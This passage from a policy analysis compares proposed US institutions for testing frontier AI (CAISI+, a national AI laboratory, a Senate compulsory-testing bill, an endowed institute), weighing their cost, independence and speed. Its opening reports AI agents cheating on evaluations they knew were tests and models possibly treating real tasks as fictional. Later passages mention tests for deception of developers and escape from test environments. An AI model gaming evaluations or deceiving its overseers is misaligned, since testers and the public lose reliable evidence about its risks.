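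In the July incidents, OpenAI's agents knew they were being evaluated, since they were trying to cheat. This did not restrain them, apparently because they were trying to get a high score. In AISI's accident, the institute could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. A model used to artificial tests might do harm in the real world because it thinks the situation is not real.

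More realistic tests would help, but realism is what led to AISI's accident. The institute had connected its agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker has. Cutting the connection protects outsiders but also makes the test easier for a capable model to detect. Institutes could avoid some of this difficulty by studying records of what models do in ordinary use, where there is less to suggest a test. Those records belong to the companies and include customers' private conversations, so an institute would need the companies' consent and a way to search the records without reading everything in them.

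## Which designs have been proposed, and would they work better?

Many of the institutes' difficulties come from how governments set them up, though better tests would also help. Officials can stop the US centre from publishing, AISI gets access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither body can match industry pay. A government that wants a better institution also needs time to build it.

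The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre called CAISI+. The federation has also proposed a separate National AI Laboratory, set up as an FFRDC. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models whether or not their developers agree. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute paper, argues for a small endowed institute outside government.

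| Design | Host | Main work | Money | Powers over companies | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | Commerce Department | Testing, emergency warnings, research | $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set up | None at first | First steps within 6 months, full capacity after 18 |
| National AI Laboratory, small version | Contractor working for the Commerce Department | Prototype of the full laboratory | A few tens of millions of dollars a year | None | Within two years |
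| National AI Laboratory, full version | Same | Measurement, standards, security, export controls | Comparable to a centre that costs $130 million a year | None | Within two years |
| Senate bill | Energy Department | Compulsory testing, advice to Congress | Not stated | Can demand weights, code and training data | 90 days after becoming law |
| Endowed institute | Independent | Research on incentives and governance | About $12 million a year from a $250 million endowment | None | A few scholars first, endowment over about two years |

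### A bigger US centre

CAISI+ would stay in NIST but do much more than test models. It would have one unit for emergencies and another for research on keeping advanced AI reliable and under control. A law would make its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, where the president's most senior officials discuss security. The director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence summary or call an emergency meeting of the council's senior committees. Everyone would then know whose job it was to report an alarming result to the White House, which is far from clear at present.

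The centre would also have a small, heavily protected computing facility with 128 to 512 AI processors. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models, but testing a finished model takes far fewer. A model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so even the smallest proposed facility could run up to five copies at once.

The facility would have no connection to outside networks, and its builders would aim for level 5, RAND's highest security level. Less sensitive tests would run on the Energy Department's computers. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the centre could not hold companies' model weights without a secure enough facility.

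Security probably accounts for most of the set-up cost. If each processor cost $50,000, 512 of them would cost about $26 million, a sixth of the lowest estimate. The estimate may also be too low, because the federation says that no data centre yet meets the required standard and that meeting it will take new research.

Congress has moved in this direction with much less money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously on 25 June to put the US centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, under a third of CAISI+'s lowest running cost. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment because nobody could yet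 say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

### A national laboratory for AI

The National AI Laboratory would work alongside the centre instead of replacing it. Its scientists would study how to measure AI models and predict their behaviour, and would look for security flaws in American and foreign models. They would also develop methods for international standards and advise the Commerce Department on export controls. The laboratory and the centre would regularly exchange staff.

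The Federation of American Scientists proposes a small version and a full version. The small one, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would employ dozens of people and cost about as much as the department's existing cybersecurity FFRDC. It could not cover the whole mission, but it would show whether the idea works. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute.

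Starting small is sensible when nobody knows exactly what the laboratory should do, but Congress may never pay for the rest. A few dozen people could improve the methods for testing models, but they could hardly run large biology experiments, follow every new Chinese model and answer urgent questions from ministers abroad at the same time.

A new FFRDC also has to meet a need that no existing source can. The federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute works mainly on defence, the cybersecurity FFRDC doesn't do general model evaluation, and Los Alamos mostly uses AI to speed up science. Yet in October 2026 the federation proposed that four existing centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, test models for hacking ability. The two proposals are compatible because the October one covers only cyber risks, but an official who opposed a new laboratory would certainly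 cite it as evidence that existing centres could do the work.

### Tests that companies cannot refuse

The Senate bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The system's developer would have to take part in an Energy Department programme and hand over the code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused, or deployed a system without cooperating, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

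The programme's testers would try to get past each system's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. They would look for loss of control, misuse by foreign adversaries and attempts by a system to deceive its makers. The developer would get a formal report. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for licensing and for monitoring AI hardware. If superintelligence seemed likely, the options could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

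The bill would require developers to cooperate with the tests but not to pass them. If the department found that a model could help an amateur grow a virus, the bill would not stop the company from releasing it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, similarly notes that the bill includes no power to oversee developers. The post still calls the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, because of the penalties for withholding information, and predicts that active regulation would follow. The sponsors seem to want roughly this, since the test results are supposed to guide later rules.

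The duty to take part applies to developers who have begun to train a system, so the department could apparently examine a model that its maker meant to keep for internal use. None of the other designs offers this useful feature.

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is a weaker feature. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it, and a small model specialised in biology might already. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

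The bill also has no budget and seems unlikely to pass soon. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess.

### An institute that never sees a model

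Wallsten thinks governments lack ideas more than they lack tests. After the Second World War, researchers at RAND and elsewhere spent about fifteen years developing concepts such as second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. Governments later used these concepts in negotiations. AI policy has no similar concepts, and Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety".

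The proposed institute would have fourteen resident scholars, including economists, computer scientists and specialists in international relations. They would check each year whether companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do, build mathematical models of competition between developers, write scenarios for regulators and investigate failures. The plan is deliberately modest, whereas Bengio's network would need several national laboratories, and the most detailed plan for a European "CERN for AI" that Wallsten cites has a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

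Wallsten says the institute would need no access to companies' models, just as the nuclear strategists did not need enriched uranium. That is partly true, since a scholar can study why companies race each other without testing Claude. But a scholar studying whether a safety framework restrains a company would want to know how often its leaders had overruled the safety team, and outsiders seldom learn that. RAND's analysts worked with secret military information, which this institute would not have.

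It would therefore be a poor source of early warnings. It could not have told British businesses that Mythos could attack a whole network. It might have helped work out what the companies and governments would do once they knew, which AISI's tests cannot show.

### Using laboratories that already exist

Other recent proposals would give new duties to existing bodies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the most ambitious of these, was published in November 2026. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define levels of hazard for AI and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks.

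The scale is based on the Energy Department's system for nuclear sites and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The hazard at a nuclear site depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure, whereas an AI model's hazard rating would depend on tests that go out of date within months and that the model may recognise as tests. The agencies would have six months to publish the first levels, which is ambitious for so many organisations, and would then have to keep revising them.

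Members of Congress have made smaller proposals along the same lines. Under a House draft bill, NIST and the Energy Department would build testing centres with federal laboratories and private firms (Cybersecurity Dive). A bill from Senator Warner's office would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape a closed test environment (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

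### Could politicians interfere?

CAISI+'s direct line would get a warning to the president quickly but would not reach anyone else. The present centre already has closer ties to the White House, but by November it had not resumed regular publication. A president who disliked a finding could also replace the director. The federation includes some protection against this: a five-year authorisation, which is longer than a presidential term, annual reports to Congress, and a review by Congress's audit office after three years. A duty to publish would do more, because hospitals and banks could then act on a warning that the president had ignored.

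Scientists at the National AI Laboratory would work for a contractor, so a commerce secretary could not simply dismiss them. The secretary would still choose most of their tasks, some of them commercial. The laboratory is supposed to help American companies sell AI abroad by showing that their products are trustworthy, and a finding that a leading American model was dangerous would hinder that work. The Energy Department has a similar conflict because it promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. Tests in its programme would also be classified, although Congress would get an updated plan every year.

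The endowed institute has the best protection. Donors would have no seats on its board, no veto and no right to take back their money. Meta used an irrevocable trust of $280 million to separate itself from the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. An institute outside government still needs such rules. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though the institute was influential and had outside money. Wallsten blames the institute's poor fit with the university's structure.

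However, the order in which Wallsten would raise the money could give AI companies influence over the institute's research. The institute would begin with a small commitment, probably from a few AI companies and foundations, and use its early research to attract the $250 million. It would therefore choose its first subjects while asking AI companies for most of its future income. The companies would have much less influence if they paid the whole endowment before the first scholar arrived, but they may not want to pay for an institute that hasn't produced anything.

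Independence also limits the institute's access to government secrets. Officials cannot easily pressure fourteen scholars who work in a distant town and have their own endowment, but they have little reason to show those scholars intelligence on foreign hackers or the details of nuclear weapons. Staff at an institute closer to government would know more about the threats but have less control over what they could say.

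### Could companies refuse?

Only the Senate bill would remove the need for a company's permission. CAISI+ would continue the centre's voluntary agreements while the White House studied whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, could support compulsory access, incident reports and legal demands for evidence. The National AI Laboratory would have no power to demand anything. A secure facility might make voluntary cooperation easier, since companies could no longer object that the government had nowhere safe to keep their weights.

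The bill's minimum fine, $1 million a day, is small for the largest developers. OpenAI spent that much about every six minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A full year of fines would come to $365 million, less than 4% of what it reportedly took in that quarter. A court could impose more, and few companies would want to break a federal law openly. But a fine based on revenue, like the European one, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

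Compulsory access would also leave the Energy Department holding weights that thieves would badly want, and the bill provides no money for a place to keep them. The CAISI+ plan includes a design for such a building but no right to demand the weights.

### What the extra money buys

CAISI+ looks extraordinarily expensive beside an ordinary FFRDC:

*CAISI+, lowest budget: $67 million ÷ 80 technical staff = about $840,000 each*

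*CAISI+, highest budget: $155 million ÷ 150 technical staff = about $1.03 million each*

*Software Engineering Institute: $130 million ÷ 700 staff = about $190,000 each*

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the CAISI+ figures include only technical staff and the Software Engineering Institute's figure includes everyone. In the federation's breakdown, roughly three-quarters of CAISI+'s employees would do research or security work. If those are the technical staff, the lowest budget would support a total staff of about 107 and the highest about 200, or $630,000 to $780,000 per person. That is still three to four times the Software Engineering Institute's figure.

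Salaries explain only part of the difference. CAISI+ would stay in the civil service and would have to rely on special hiring rules, the higher federal pay scales and retention bonuses. At an illustrative $300,000 each, 80 technical employees would cost $24 million, leaving $43 million of the lowest budget for support staff, computing, experiments and a building secured against foreign intelligence services. Most of the extra money would help good evaluators do their work but would not by itself attract them.

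The National AI Laboratory's contractor, by contrast, could pay well above federal rates if the budget allowed it. But $130 million, the price of the Software Engineering Institute, would not be enough for 700 leading AI researchers. An average of $190,000 per person, including buildings and computers, could not match what AI companies pay new PhDs. If the laboratory spent as much per technical employee as CAISI+, the same budget would support between 125 and 155 technical employees.

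Wallsten's institute would spend about $860,000 per resident scholar, although this also covers a large visiting programme. Pay is less of an obstacle there because AI companies, although they hire economists, compete less fiercely for specialists in international relations than for people who can train models. The Senate bill does not address pay. The Energy Department could at least avoid civil-service pay scales by giving the work to its contractor-run laboratories.

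### How long would each take?

Creating an FFRDC is slow even when nobody objects. In April 2008 the Department of Homeland Security gave notice that it would set up an engineering centre, and in 2009 it chose the non-profit MITRE to run it. The federation estimates that it takes 12 to 18 months to go from such a notice to full operation. The Commerce Department's cybersecurity centre took 17 months just to reach a contract. These periods exclude the time an agency needs beforehand to win support and money.

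At AISI's February 2026 rate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow as follows while the government set up the laboratory:

*after 12 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) = about 6 times*

*after 18 months: 2^(18 ÷ 4.7) = about 14 times*

The AI models that led Congress to fund the laboratory would be obsolete by the time it opened. This is a good reason to give the laboratory long-term problems, such as the science of measurement, and to leave urgent testing to an existing body.

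CAISI+ has the advantage of starting from the present centre. Within six months it could arrange to use the Energy Department's classified computers and agree with companies on emergency access to models. The secure facility would take much longer, because construction would begin only 12 to 18 months into the plan. The early steps seem realistic, since Britain's taskforce was testing unreleased models within ten months.

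The Senate bill allows 90 days to establish a programme, a deadline an official could meet by appointing a director and reserving some offices. The Energy Department's laboratories already have cleared scientists and secure computers, so testing could follow fairly soon if Congress also provided money. The endowed institute is designed to work slowly, because Wallsten expects its basic research to take a decade or more. But if it had not influenced any decision by a government or a company within five years, Wallsten would want its founders to redesign or close it.

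### Do private testers make a public institute unnecessary?

Companies already test their own models, and private evaluators are quick and skilled. The federal government might take about as long to advertise a job as METR took to report on OpenAI's agents. Congress could therefore require audits and let private firms carry them out.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes an unusual safeguard, a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry. The concern comes from finance, where firms have sometimes been reluctant to criticise the clients whose fees they depend on. The bill would also give developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that harmed nobody.

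Self-testing has a weaker record as a safeguard, because a company can change the standard it tests against. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. Wallsten recounts that it cited competitive pressure. The company would now delay development only if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. The Future of Life Institute compared seven leading companies in 2025 and gave none of them above a D for planning against existential dangers.

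Private auditors can fix part of this problem, but they can't judge an answer about nuclear weapons without access to classified information, and someone has to check their work. A public institute could write the hardest tests, check a sample of the audits and take the classified cases. Some legislators seem to see room for both. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists provisions on the US centre and defines "independent verification organizations" that would do the private audits.

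### Should there be a regulator instead?

Other critics think research is too mild a response. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aircraft. Before releasing a model, developers would need a certificate showing that they could contain it, and releasing a model without one would be a crime. A company could ignore an institute that can only advise.

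Wallsten takes a subtler version of this criticism from the political scientist Steven Callander. Regulating a new industry is a race between officials learning how it works and companies gaining political influence. If a government spends ten years building an institute to study the problem, the industry may be too powerful to regulate by then, even if the research is excellent.

There is a good argument against waiting for an institute to finish its work before regulating, but regulators need scientists too. The EU gave its AI Office strong powers before it had enough technical staff to use them well. A regulator that certified models without good tests would delay some safe ones and approve some dangerous ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids choosing between regulation and research by sponsoring a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and the Senate bill at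 least sets a date by which research has to lead to recommendations.

The administration may already have some of a regulator's influence without its openness. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the unpublished framework for testing frontier models a "de facto" licensing system, although the executive order behind it rules out compulsory licences. In October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Companies and the public could more easily challenge a regulator with published rules and a separate scientific institute.

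### Would it slow useful technology?

Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Wallsten reviews research that offers a more careful case for restraint. Heavy rules can protect large companies from small competitors that cannot afford to comply, and developers learn some things about safety only when people use their products. A month's delay to a model that helps design medicines also harms patients, even though nobody can identify them.

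These drawbacks come mainly from rules that delay releases, and three of the four designs have no such rules. A body that tests a model alongside its developer need not delay the release. The exception is the Senate bill, which sets no limit on how long the tests may take or how often the department may ask for more material, so a company could not be sure when it had cooperated enough to release its model. Congress could fix this with a time limit, perhaps the 30 days in the present voluntary scheme, after which the company could release the model unless another law prevented it.

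Public testing can also help the industry. A hospital may buy an AI system sooner if an independent body has measured how often it fails, and a small developer that can't afford its own virologists could use the institute's tests. The federation compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which damaged the whole American nuclear industry. The strict regulation that followed also made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so developers have good reason to want dangers found early, while modest precautions are still enough.

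Wallsten raises a more basic doubt, questioning whether any institution can anticipate a technology like AI. Nuclear weapons were a clear danger in the hands of a few states, while AI has millions of users and its harms are mixed up with its benefits. If no institution can anticipate it, people will have to adapt as they did to the internet, through technical standards, competition and piecemeal laws. This may well be right for AI's effects on work, politics and culture, but it is much less convincing for hacking and biological weapons, where AISI and Los Alamos can already measure what was once a vague fear.
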